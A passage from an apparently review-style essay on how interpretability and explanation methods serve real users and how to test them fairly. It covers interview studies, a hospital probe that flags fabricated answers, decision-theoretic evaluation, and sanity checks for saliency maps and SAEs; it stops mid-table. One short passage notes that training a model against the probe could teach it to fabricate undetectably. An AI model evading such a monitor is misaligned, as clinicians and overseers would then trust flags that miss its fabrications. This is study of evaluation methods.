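Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about fifty people from roughly thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. Companies often said they wanted to explain decisions to the people affected, but the explanations mostly went to their own engineers, who used them to debug models. Engineers were the audience in five of the eight deployments the study summarises, and loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators were the audience in the other three.

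Organisations kept explanations internal for several reasons. One insurer wanted to use influence functions to tell drivers which past customers had most influenced their premium. The computation was too slow to run for each customer, and when the insurer did run it, the method kept selecting the same outliers, who had influenced everyone's premium but were unlike any other customer. Other organisations worried that explanations would leak private data, or found that the explanations conflicted with experts' judgement because the model had learned a spurious correlation.

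Bhatt and colleagues also found that organisations lacked a way to decide why they wanted an explanation. They recommended identifying the people who will receive the explanation, asking them what they would need to understand, trust or contest a prediction, and finding out what they will do with the explanation.

Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies and found that people often used explanations in conversations with colleagues. They distinguished people who build a model, people who look for faults in it (domain experts, product managers and auditors) and people who use its output. At some companies in regulated industries, builders and auditors wrote a "model white paper" together before the model existed, explaining what each input feature meant and why using it wouldn't break the law. A consultant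 said that the most important features were usually banal, but that a client might find something new to act on in the fifth or sixth most important. If an explanation is meant to help two people with different knowledge agree, testing it on one person working alone would miss part of its value.

Both studies predate the spread of large language models, and both recruited largely through the researchers' own networks. The closest successor, *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025), is based on interviews with 15 people, ten of them in industry, held between December 2023 and September 2024. The most common methods were SHAP (eight people) and LIME (seven), two established forms of feature attribution. None of the 15 named SAEs or circuits. Eleven said their methods were not sufficient for their goals.

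Thirteen of the 15 wanted explanations at least partly to justify a model's outputs or win people's trust. One said that the point was to "remove the blockage of the AI implementations and reassure the clients". Suresh and colleagues also came across this need, but left persuasion out of their scheme because it is the company's goal, not the goal of the person receiving the explanation. Persuasion is also a problem for the definition of actionability. An explanation that persuades a hospital to buy a system has led to a decision that nobody would have made otherwise, even if it is completely unfaithful to the model. Trust is a useful outcome only if people trust the system more when it is right and less when it is wrong.

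Industry practice has shown signs of change since 2019. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of field research, cites studies since 2023 in which practitioners are adopting explanation toolkits in daily work and increasingly customising the output of SHAP and LIME to show the features that matter most to a particular audience. This suggests that companies have begun to consider audiences, though they mostly use methods that are about a decade old.

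For deployment engineers, the most relevant recent study is *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), which interviewed 19 people who evaluate products built on language models. It deliberately selected people who write prompts and integrate existing models, so it can't show how common such jobs are. But it describes readers whom interpretability papers rarely address. They can use a finding only if it leads them to change the prompt or another part of the product.

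Neither these studies nor the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues contains much about patients, loan applicants or other people affected by a model's decisions. Only six of the survey's 34 respondents worked in industry.

### One signal, four readers

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to answer clinicians' questions, and researchers have trained a probe to estimate from the model's internal activity whether an answer is fabricated. Orgad and colleagues cite real examples of similar work, including Kadavath and colleagues (2022). A typical paper might report that "a probe on layer 20 predicts fabricated answers". None of the people described below could act on that sentence alone.

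Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are fabricated. The probe flags 40 of those 50, along with 95 of the 950 sound answers, for a total of 135 flags.

For a developer, the claim becomes that the model fabricates most often on certain kinds of question. The developer needs a list of flagged questions grouped by topic, and would use it to add training examples that teach the model to admit ignorance on those topics. A fair test would train two copies of the model, one on examples chosen with the probe and one on the same number chosen without it. The developer would then compare how often each copy fabricates on new questions and how often it refuses questions it could have answered. Training the model directly to lower the probe's score would be risky, because the model might learn to fabricate in ways the probe doesn't detect, which would also make the probe unreliable for everyone else who uses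 it.

The deployment engineer needs a different statement: "If staff review the 135 flagged answers, they will catch 40 of the 50 fabrications." Reviewing 135 answers at random would catch about seven. The action is to hold flagged answers for review, and whether this is worthwhile depends on costs. If an answer has probability *p* of being fabricated, a review costs *c*, and a fabrication that gets through costs *L*, then a review that reliably catches fabrications is worthwhile when

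*p* × *L* > *c*

The average *p* over the flagged answers is 40/135, or about 0.3, so the reviews are worthwhile if missing a fabrication is more than about 3.4 times as bad as having to do a review. To set the threshold well, the engineer needs scores that work as probabilities. A paper doesn't provide these if it shows only that fabricated answers tend to score higher than sound ones. The test is to compare the probe with a simpler signal on the hospital's own questions, allowing the same number of reviews for each. For example, the simpler method could ask the model the same question several times and flag answers that disagree.

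The clinician sees one answer at a time. Seven in ten flags are false alarms, and about one in 86 unflagged answers is fabricated. A score of 0.83 is little help to someone about to prescribe a drug. A warning such as "This dose may be invented, so check it in the formulary" is much better, but the probe can't produce it alone because it doesn't identify which part of the answer is doubtful. The test should compare whether clinicians who see the warnings make fewer wrong decisions in the time they have than clinicians who don't. It has to include the fabrications that the probe misses, since people may check less carefully when no warning appears.

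An auditor deciding whether to approve the system or demand changes would ask how many fabricated answers reach clinicians, whether some groups of patients are worse affected, and whether staff review the flagged answers. The best test is to run the whole system, including the reviewers, on questions with known answers that the vendor has never seen. This test doesn't require the probe. Calderon and Reichart expect regulators to prefer methods like this, which need only a model's inputs and outputs. For this auditor, the probe is one of the things to inspect, and a paper that offers it as an auditing tool would have to show that it reveals something this test doesn't.

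A patient who received the wrong dose would instead need a record of whether the system flagged the answer and who decided to use it anyway. The probe makes this record possible only if the engineer stores its scores.

### Skill and access

A clinician or an auditor may also lack the specialist skill to use the probe. The people interviewed by Dhaini and colleagues also complained that some software libraries were unmaintained, that explanations took too long to compute, and that their usual methods weren't feasible on the largest language models.

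Calderon and Reichart recommend user-friendly code and guides for people without technical training. These would help a clinician run a method, but developers can also lack the medical knowledge to interpret its results. Dhaini and colleagues give the example of an NLP engineer trying to make sense of explanations about medical texts. The engineer can't use better software to judge whether a highlighted symptom is relevant, so developers and clinicians may need each other's help equally.

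The other obstacle is access to weights and internal activity. Orgad and colleagues point out that outsiders often lack this access for the most powerful models, although worries about those models motivate much of the research. It is hard to say how much of the literature needs it. Calderon and Reichart classify 84.6% of the NLP papers as using methods specific to one model, but that category includes explanations the model writes itself, which anyone can get by prompting it.

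If the hospital reaches its assistant over the internet through a vendor, it can't run the probe, but the vendor could run it and send a score with each answer. The researchers' real audience would then be the vendor, which would need evidence that customers would use the score and that computing it wouldn't slow the product down. The hospital would have to trust the score or check it against answers it has verified itself. With an open-weight model, the hospital could run the probe itself, but it would need someone who knows how, and probably a new probe whenever it changed models.

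### What the law asks for

Orgad and colleagues write that the EU AI Act "mandates explainability for high-risk AI systems". The two most relevant articles are narrower than this suggests. Article 13 requires a high-risk system to come with instructions and to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation when certain decisions based on such a system significantly affect them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither article requires anyone to examine a model's internal activity.

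The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older European law, also serves the people affected by automated decisions. Bhatt and colleagues note that it requires "meaningful information about the logic involved", and Suresh and colleagues cite the right it gives people to contest such decisions. American banks have more procedural duties under supervisory guidance known as SR 11-7, which requires them to check that a model is conceptually sound, monitor it and analyse its outcomes. Some of the data scientists whom Bhatt and colleagues interviewed wanted explanations to check conceptual soundness, by seeing whether small changes in an input produced suspiciously large changes in the output.

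Industry experts told Dhaini and colleagues that new regulations such as the EU's AI Act had unclear requirements, and asked for precise ones they could check methods against. Until those exist, a paper that claims to "support compliance" should at least name the provision, who must give the explanation and who receives it. Under Article 86 of the Act, for example, a bank may have to give a rejected applicant an explanation of a decision based on a model whose weights the bank has never had.

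## How can one test whether an explanation helps people decide?

An explanation can reach the right people and be clear to them without improving their decisions. The direct test is to compare the decisions people make with and without the explanation. Such studies are slow and expensive, so researchers usually measure something cheaper and assume that it tracks the quality of people's decisions.

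### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations by who takes part and what they do. In application-grounded evaluation, experts do their real work or a part of it. For example, doctors diagnose patients using the explanation, and researchers check whether they do as well as doctors given explanations by another person.

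In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified task. Given an explanation and an input, they might predict the model's output or work out how to change the input to get a different output. Researchers can recruit more people this way and don't have to pay for experts' time.

Functionally grounded evaluation involves no experiments with people. Researchers pick a formal property, such as how few features an explanation uses, and show that their method scores well on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this suitable mainly when earlier experiments with people had shown that the property matters. They also accepted it when a method is immature or when experimenting on people would be unethical.

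The cheaper levels are informative only if good scores on them predict good decisions in real work. People may find it easy to make predictions from a short explanation that omits the one fact a doctor needs. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed studying the connection with a large table of people's performance, with a row for each real task and a column for each method. Patterns in the table might reveal which features of a task matter, such as whether the user has seconds at a bedside or days in a laboratory. The table would be very expensive to fill because every cell would require its own experiment.

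Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a more modest version, which they call task-grounded evaluation. Researchers test several kinds of explanation with people who do a particular task, then check whether an automatic score predicts which explanations help. If it does, they can use the score to screen new methods for that task. Without this check, the score may belong to what Moshkovitz and colleagues call a "phantom" category of measures, which are mathematically precise but practically meaningless. They see the validated score as a complement to experiments with people, which is sensible because a correlation across half a dozen methods is weak evidence about a new method that works differently.

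Testing explanations on simplified tasks assumes that the results carry over to real decisions, and that assumption has failed at least once. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports that Buçinca and colleagues (2020) found that neither results on simplified tasks nor people's own ratings predicted results on the actual decision tasks. User satisfaction is therefore a poor substitute for measuring decisions. In a later experiment by Buçinca's group, designs that made people think for themselves reduced overreliance on the AI more than simple explanations did, but participants liked them less. The practitioners mentioned earlier, data scientists studied by Kaur and colleagues (2020), liked explanations they misunderstood and also misused the tools.

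### Writing down the decision

Even an experiment on real decisions can be hard to interpret. Suppose auditors who see an explanation judge models correctly four percentage points more often than auditors who don't. That could be nearly all the improvement possible, or a small part of it. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman complains that Orgad and colleagues and Google DeepMind both want researchers to validate methods on concrete tasks but give only loose guidance on how to specify such a task.

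Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define a decision problem by five components. For an auditor who has to judge whether a model's training data included toxic comments, these are:

- the possible states of the world, *s* (the data included toxic comments, or it didn't)
- the available actions, *a* (flag the model, or don't)
- the signal, *v* (what the auditor sees before acting)
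- the scoring rule, *u*(*a*, *s*) (here, one point for a correct decision and none for a wrong one, so the average score is accuracy)
- the joint distribution, *p*(*v*, *s*) (how often each signal occurs together with each state)

From these one can calculate the best average score that anyone could get without the signal, R(∅), and with it, R(V):

R(∅) = maxₐ Σₛ p(s) u(a, s)

R(V) = Σᵥ p(v) maxₐ Σₛ p(s | v) u(a, s)

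Without the signal, the best anyone can do is choose the one action that scores highest on average, which gives an expected score of R(∅). Someone who sees the signal can choose the best action for each possible signal, which gives an expected score of R(V). The value of the signal is the difference, R(V) − R(∅).

A simple example of a signal is an alarm that fires for 80% of models trained on toxic data ("toxic models" below) and 20% of clean ones. The table shows how this alarm would perform on 100 models.

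| Toxic models | Alarm, toxic | Alarm, clean | No alarm, toxic | No alarm, clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 of 100 | 24 | 14 | 6 | 56 |
| 10 of 100 | 8 | 18 | 2 | 72 |

If 30 of 100 models are toxic, an auditor without the alarm does best by flagging nothing and is right 70 times. With the alarm, the auditor does best by flagging a model whenever the alarm fires, because 24 of the 38 alarms are genuine. The auditor then correctly flags 24 toxic models and correctly passes 56 non-toxic ones, so the best score rises from 0.70 to 0.80.

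If only 10 of the 100 models are toxic, an auditor who flags nothing is right 90 times. The alarm fires for 26 models, but only 8 of them are toxic, so the auditor still does best by flagging nothing, and the best score stays at 0.90. The alarm distinguishes toxic models from clean ones equally well in both cases, but under this scoring rule it improves the best score only if between 20% and 80% of models are toxic.

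At the 10% rate, no redesign of the alarm's display could raise anyone's expected score above 0.90, though participants who started lower could still improve. For example, people who flag at every alarm score 0.80, and a display that discouraged them from doing so would help. But they would only have learned to ignore the alarm, which they might also have done if told that toxic models are rare. Guo and colleagues regard gains of this kind as a sign of a badly designed task.

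### One scoring rule for participants, another for the analysis

Suppose an auditor loses five points for missing a toxic model and one for a false flag. When 10% of models are toxic, an auditor without the alarm still does best by flagging nothing, and loses 50 points per 100 models. An auditor who flags at every alarm loses 10 points for the two missed models and 18 for the false flags, or 28 in total. The alarm nearly halves the loss, although it didn't help when auditors were scored on accuracy.

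A study can reach the wrong conclusion if participants work to one scoring rule and researchers judge them by another. Suppose researchers tell participants that a miss counts five times as much as a false alarm, but then report accuracy. Participants with the alarm flag every case where it fires and score 0.80. A control group without the alarm flags nothing and scores 0.90. The alarm appears to have done harm, although both groups made the best possible decisions under the rule they were given.

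Hullman says researchers often make this mistake, or give participants no scoring rule and leave them to guess. She thinks participants need to know at least the possible states, the available actions, the scoring rule and how common each state is.

She also suggests asking participants how probable they think each state is, which helps show why they decide badly. At the 10% rate, an alarm should raise the probability that a model is toxic from 10% to about 31%. If decisions are scored by accuracy, someone who answers 31% and then flags the model has understood the alarm but chosen the wrong action, while someone who answers 80% has misread the alarm. To encourage honest answers, researchers need a proper scoring rule, under which people can't do better on average than by reporting what they believe. Guo and colleagues show how to derive one from any decision problem. But the rule derived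 from accuracy depends only on whether the answer is above or below 50%, so 10% and 31% get the same score. A finer rule, such as squared error, would favour 31%.

Sometimes nobody knows the right scoring rule. Doctors, for instance, may treat a missed diagnosis as worse in a young patient than in an old one. In such cases, Guo and colleagues recommend calculating a signal's value under a range of rules, each with a different probability threshold at which the decision-maker would switch actions, and reporting the lowest value. At the 10% rate, the alarm helps only auditors who would start flagging at a probability between 3% and 31%. Its lowest value over all possible thresholds is zero, so this calculation is informative only if researchers can first rule out some thresholds.

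### What an explanation can add

Guo and colleagues prove a result that seems at first to make explanations pointless. Let *x* be the details of a case, including everything the model took as input, let *ŷ* be the model's prediction, and let *z* be an explanation computed from the two. For an ideal reasoner, who knows the joint distribution and makes no mistakes in calculation,

R(x, ŷ, z) = R(x, ŷ)

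The explanation *z* adds no information because the reasoner could have worked it out from the input *x* and the prediction *ŷ*. Any plan for acting on *z* is also a plan for acting on *x* and *ŷ*, with the added step of calculating *z*. Similarly, the total on a receipt adds no information to the list of prices, though most shoppers are glad to have it.

An explanation could help people because they fall short of the ideal reasoner. They may take in only part of a long patient record, and a heat map could direct them to the lines that matter. Or they may understand the evidence but act on it badly. They could then compare the features the explanation highlights with the ones they would have expected, to judge whether to accept the AI's prediction.

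Someone who has no idea how the evidence relates to the answer would need an explanation that includes an explicit estimate of how likely the prediction is to be right.

Guo and colleagues use these ideas to define three quantities:

| Quantity | Formula | Question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theoretic value | R(X) − R(∅) | How much could anyone gain on this task by using the details of each case? |
| Human-complementary value | R(X) − R(H) | How much of the available information is missing from people's unaided decisions? |
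| Behavioural value | B(with) − B(without) | How much better do people score when they have the explanation? |

R(X), the theoretical benchmark, is the score of an ideal reasoner who sees all the details of each case. R(H) is the score of an ideal reasoner who sees only the decisions people made without the explanation. It measures the information in those decisions, so it can be higher than people's own accuracy. For example, if people were wrong four times out of five on a yes-or-no question, the reasoner would choose the opposite answer each time and score 0.80. B is the average score of real people, whom the researchers randomly assign to see the explanation or not.

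The theoretic value depends only on the task, not on any explanation, so researchers can estimate it before they recruit anyone and choose another task if there is little to gain. They can then collect some unaided decisions and check whether an explanation contains anything that people aren't already using.

### Experiments with people

Guo and colleagues applied this method to two published experiments. In the first, by Lai and Tan (2019), participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Their unaided decisions contained only about a fifth of the available information, so participants had plenty of room to improve. Heat maps over the words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and similar reviews shown as examples raised it by 8 (4 to 11).

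Heat maps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10), so most of the benefit of the real heat maps may not have depended on which words they highlighted. Without this control, the experiment would have looked like good evidence for the attribution method.

In the second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), participants judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. Four kinds of explanation, including some written by experts, changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Participants' own decisions already reflected almost all the information in the explanations. Guo and colleagues say their framework would have predicted this outcome before the study began. That is plausible, but they made the calculation afterwards, and two cases are too few to test the framework well.

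The ideal scores are also only approximate upper limits. Every review is different, so a naive estimate of the joint distribution would let the ideal reasoner memorise the answers. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues group similar reviews and treat each group as one signal. They warn that the ideal score may then no longer be an upper limit for people who see the original reviews, as participants in both experiments did.

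The null result for sentiment is not unusual. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which found that adding explanations to AI advice didn't significantly improve people's decisions.

One reason may be that people hardly read the explanations. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, 283 online participants each predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice, saw the advice of an AI that was right in 73% of cases, and then made a final choice. One group saw only the advice. The others also saw which features had mattered most, shown as highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or text.

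In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice and any accompanying explanation. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those who took this test missed it. The case was easy and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. Participants generally spent about half as long on the advice when the AI agreed with them. They seem to have wanted an explanation mainly when the advice surprised them.

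When the AI disagreed with them, participants changed their minds 42.9% of the time. Compared with no explanation, text explanations multiplied the odds of a change by 6.5 and bar charts by 4.9, although both estimates are very imprecise (the interval for text runs from 2.0 to 21.7). Much of the persuasion seems to have come from the presentation, since all the formats presented the same kind of information.

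An explanation that persuades people to adopt an AI's answer helps only if it does so mainly when the AI is right. Among participants with no previous experience of AI, those who saw text switched to the AI's answer in 76.7% of cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, but also in 73.3% of cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. For participants with experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%, so they were more selective but still made many mistakes of both kinds.

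Across all groups, accuracy rose from 65.5% before the advice to 72.3% after it. This rise measures the effect of the advice, not the behavioural value of the explanations, because it includes people who saw no explanation. Participants would have reached about the same final accuracy by always following the AI. Spillner and colleagues had planned a different study and did this exploratory analysis after the results surprised them, so the patterns need confirmation. None of the participants was an expert in student support, and experts with more at stake might read more carefully.

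### An audit with SAE features

Guo and colleagues come closest to testing mechanistic interpretability in a version of the toxic-data audit. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones. For each test prompt, they picked one of the two models at random and had it continue the text. The auditor saw the prompt, the continuation and descriptions of one to five of the most important SAE features, and had to say whether the model was the toxic one.

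For an ideal reasoner, the value of the features levelled off after three, which together contained nearly all the information needed for the task. The auditor's accuracy didn't change with one or two features, and rose by 2 percentage points with three, 3 with four and 4 with five. Guo and colleagues conclude that the auditor left much of the available information unused, and suggest training as a remedy.

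The auditor, however, was another language model, Qwen3-14B, which had also written the descriptions of the features. The experiment therefore shows how to do the calculation but provides no evidence about human auditors. It also does not meet Hullman's own standard, because the prompt gave Qwen neither a scoring rule nor the proportion of toxic models. Qwen based each decision on a single prompt, whereas a real auditor could try hundreds.

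In the audit, an explanation might also give even an ideal reasoner something new. The two models can process the same prompt differently internally and still produce the same continuation, so SAE features might contain evidence about the training data that is in neither the input nor the output. The proof above doesn't apply here because it assumes that the explanation can be calculated from the input and the prediction. An ideal reasoner with the model's weights would still learn nothing new from the features, but most outside auditors don't have the weights.

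### Agreement with experts

Some researchers instead test whether an explanation cites the kinds of evidence that an expert would use. *The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) does this for explanations that group parts of an input, such as regions of a photograph taken during surgery. The researchers worked with experts on six datasets from cosmology, psychology and medicine, and found that popular explanation methods scored poorly. For the surgical images, experts had marked the organs, and a group scores well if it closely overlaps one organ. Each pixel receives the average score of the groups that contain it, or zero if none does, and the final score is the average over all pixels.

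*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to explanations that language models write. For each of seven tasks, an AI tool drafted a list of criteria from the literature, and experts revised and approved it, leaving about 90% of the entries unchanged. One criterion for sepsis is that being over 65 makes it more likely to progress quickly. A language model then splits an explanation into separate claims, gives zero to any that the input doesn't support, and compares the rest with the criteria, giving 1 for full agreement, 0.5 for partial agreement and 0 for none. The explanation's score is the average across its claims, so one whose four claims score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 would get 0.625. The six models tested generally did better in cosmology and psychology than in medicine, and on sepsis they rarely scored above 0.55.

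Jin and colleagues describe their benchmark as application-grounded. Under Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, it is functionally grounded, because experts helped design the measure but nobody uses an explanation to do a task. The same is true of T-FIX, and Havaldar and colleagues leave the effect on practitioners' decisions to future work.

The distinction is important because a plausible explanation may be useless or even harmful. Havaldar and colleagues describe two models that both correctly warn of sepsis. The first model's explanation cites the patient's fever and fast heart rate and scores high, while the second's cites an age of 37 and visible distress and scores low. But if the second model did rely on the patient's age, its explanation is the one that should worry a clinician.

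The pneumonia model that Lipton discussed, which rated patients with asthma as lower risk, is another example. A faithful explanation of its predictions would contradict medical knowledge and score badly, but it would show the hospital that it should not use the model for triage. If a language model instead explained the predictions with a conventional list of risk factors, that explanation would score well and hide the problem.

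Havaldar and colleagues found no consistent link between a model's accuracy and its agreement with experts. They take this to mean that expert agreement is a separate quality which current models lack. The result could also mean that explanations of wrong answers sound as expert as explanations of right ones, in which case clinicians can't use them to decide which answers to accept. Explanations in familiar terms may still be easier to check against the patient's record. To test this, researchers could give clinicians a mixture of right and wrong answers, some with explanations that score high on expert agreement and some with explanations that score low, and count how many errors the clinicians catch with each kind.

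### What the framework leaves out

The choice of decision problem can determine the result. If half of all models were toxic, the alarm in the earlier example would raise the best score from 0.50 to 0.80, but at the example's 10% rate it would not improve the score. Guo and colleagues picked between their two models at random, which makes about half the cases toxic, a proportion that few real auditors are likely to face. Hullman accepts that the choice is subjective, but argues for writing it down so that, when two studies disagree, readers can trace the disagreement to a particular part of the set-up.

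The scoring rule can also omit burdens, such as extra time, that matter to the people involved. Participants in the experiment by Spillner and colleagues took about four times as long to make their final choice with a text explanation as without one. A score based on accuracy doesn't count that time, which would matter on a busy hospital ward.

Open-ended discovery fits the framework poorly. Guo and colleagues require a state that the researchers can check and a scoring rule defined in advance for every action. They describe an audit in which the auditor has to identify a hidden bias in a model's training data, but the possible answers must come from a defined set. A researcher can meet that condition by planting the bias, as in the hidden-goal exercises described earlier. When an auditor examines a newly released model, however, nobody knows which answers the set should include.

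Doshi-Velez and Kim had already noted the difficulty for science. They wrote that when the goal is knowledge, it cannot be completely specified, and the best people can do is ask for explanations they can turn into knowledge. An explanation may also help somebody else make a later decision. It is hard to see how anyone in 2021 could have written a scoring rule for Geva and colleagues' lookup-store account, which Meng and colleagues used a year later to edit facts in a language model.

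## What is a fair and realistic test of an interpretability method?

Few interpretability methods ever reach an experiment with auditors or clinicians. Long before that stage, researchers can test the method itself, and much of the dispute about whether interpretability works is really about how to run those tests. A fair test has four requirements, and a paper can report a measurement for each:

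| Requirement | What to measure |
| --- | --- |
| Beats simple baselines | The method's score on a task, next to the score of prompting, fine-tuning or a linear probe with the same data and as much tuning |
| Faithful under intervention | How often the model's behaviour changes as the explanation predicts when researchers alter its internals |
| Generalises | How much the score varies with the random seed (the starting point of training), and whether it holds on layers, models and sizes that nobody tuned on |
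| Specific | The change in the target behaviour, and separately the change in behaviours that should stay the same |

### An explanation that ignores the model

These requirements assume that an explanation depends on the model. Some popular saliency maps hardly depend on it, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They took a trained image classifier and made a saliency map for a photograph of a bird. Then they replaced the classifier's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and remade the map after each layer. Randomizing the weights removes what the network learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change a great deal.

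The maps from guided backpropagation, a widely used method, stayed the same no matter how much of the network was randomized. The plain gradient, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would change the prediction, passed the check.

In another check, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them until it got more than 95% of them right. Such a network can only memorise its training set, so it does no better than guessing on new images. The guided backpropagation maps did change this time, but they still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and someone who saw only a map could easily have taken it for a sensible explanation.

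The failure is hard to spot because the saliency maps look right. Adebayo and colleagues found them strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that uses neither a model nor training data. A viewer sees the outline of a bird and concludes that the model relied on the bird.

Some methods fell in between. With integrated gradients, the bird was still visible after several layers were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. But the signs were scrambled, which reduced the correlation between the signed maps to about zero, so whether the method passes depends on whether the user looks at the signs.

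The result of the check turned out to depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object and trained networks to classify them by only one, such as a digit or a shape. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the check. Its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from those of a random network. One plausible reason is that when a picture has a single prominent object, any map that follows edges will outline it, whatever the network has learned. Failing the original check is therefore a good reason to doubt a method, but it doesn't establish how the method behaves on other data.

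*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) applied the same idea to SAEs. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds a direction for each feature. The researchers trained some SAEs with the decoder frozen at random values and others with the encoder frozen. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

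These baselines came close to ordinary SAEs on several standard measures. They scored 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 for how well a language model could describe the features, 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

The closest matches came mostly from the soft-frozen version, which is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of length 0.6 in a new direction set by training, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That leaves plenty of room to learn in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, where two random directions are almost at right angles. The fully frozen versions reconstructed the model's activity clearly less well, explaining 58% and 60% of its variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE.

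But on single-feature prediction, an SAE with a fully frozen decoder reached 0.70, the same as a trained one. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will match any given concept by chance. A good score on that measure is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. They present this as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs and don't claim that SAEs can't work.

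### Faithfulness, and how MIB scores it

An explanation can depend on the model and still be wrong. To find out, researchers change the model's internals and see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. For a circuit, they usually switch off everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour survives. A common score is

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

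where m measures performance on the task. In the GPT-2 example from the first section, m could be how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John" as the next word. Suppose this preference is 4 in the full model, 0 with every component switched off and 3 with only the circuit running. The circuit's faithfulness is then 0.75. "Switching off" usually means replacing a component's activity with its average or with its activity on another sentence, and this choice can affect the score.

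Larger circuits tend to score higher on faithfulness, and the whole model always scores 1, so papers that report circuits of different sizes are hard to compare. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), sets common conditions with four tasks and five models. For each method, researchers submit either circuits of several sizes or an importance score for every component. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used MIB, the final score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. A method does well if it ranks the most important components first, so that even its small circuits are faithful.

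MIB's other track concerns causal variables, the intermediate quantities a model might use to reach an answer. When a model adds two numbers, for example, one such variable is whether the units column carries a one. Researchers have to say where the model stores the variable and supply a "featurizer", a way of separating it from the rest of the activity there. Suppose the model correctly answers 42 to 27 + 15, which involves a carry. The benchmark could insert the value of the variable from 31 + 12, which has no carry. If the method has found the right variable, the model should now answer 32.

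The best methods for circuits either estimated each component's importance by attribution or learned a mask that determines which components to keep. For variables, distributed alignment search did best. It uses supervised examples to find the part of the activity that carries a variable. SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. This result is disappointing because researchers developed SAEs on the theory that single neurons mix unrelated concepts and that SAE features would be better units.

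Entrants in the BlackboxNLP competition improved on these results. For circuits, combining several methods helped, as did dropping components whose effect on behaviour was unstable. For variables, nonlinear featurizers improved results substantially. These gains are harder to interpret because a sufficiently flexible featurizer might do some of the computing itself. A successful swap would then reveal less about how the model stores the variable. One control would be to fit the same featurizer to a model with random weights, as in the saliency check.

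MIB makes methods comparable, but one track scores a circuit as a set of components without requiring anyone to explain what they do, so a method could top the leaderboard without helping anyone understand the model better. In the other track, the benchmark's designers choose the variable, so a method gets no credit for discovering one they hadn't thought of. Orgad and colleagues, citing MIB, add that many mechanistic studies examine only how a model predicts a single next token, although people use these models to write long answers. Neither track measures whether anyone could use the result outside interpretability.

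### Specificity

An intervention can have the predicted effect but also disrupt much else that the model does. RAVEL, the fact-editing test that Korznikov and colleagues used, measures both. Researchers take a model's activity for the word "Paris" and replace some of its SAE features with those for "Tokyo". If they wanted to change only the country, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The overall score is the average of a "cause" score for changing the target fact and an "isolation" score for leaving the other facts unchanged.

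An edit that did nothing would score 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, or 0.5 on average. One type of trained SAE scored 0.72–0.74, and the random baseline with a fully frozen decoder scored 0.57–0.62. The baseline's raw score was around 80% as high as the trained SAE's, but its gain over 0.5 was only about a third to a half as large. The soft-frozen baseline matched or beat the trained SAE on both measures, reaching 0.78. Reporting cause and isolation separately would make such results easier to interpret.

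### AxBench

In January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues compared steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning in *AxBench*. They used the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, and took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma 2's SAE features. Each method had to make the model include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to ordinary instructions. For prompting, a language model wrote a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept.

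A language model then judged each answer, giving 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5, and an answer with any zero rating scores zero. The scoring therefore tests specificity to some extent, because a method that makes the model ramble about bridges scores zero. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths on ten instructions per concept, using half the instructions to choose the strength and the other half to score the method.

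They also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it (0.5 is guessing). These are averages over two layers in each model:

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
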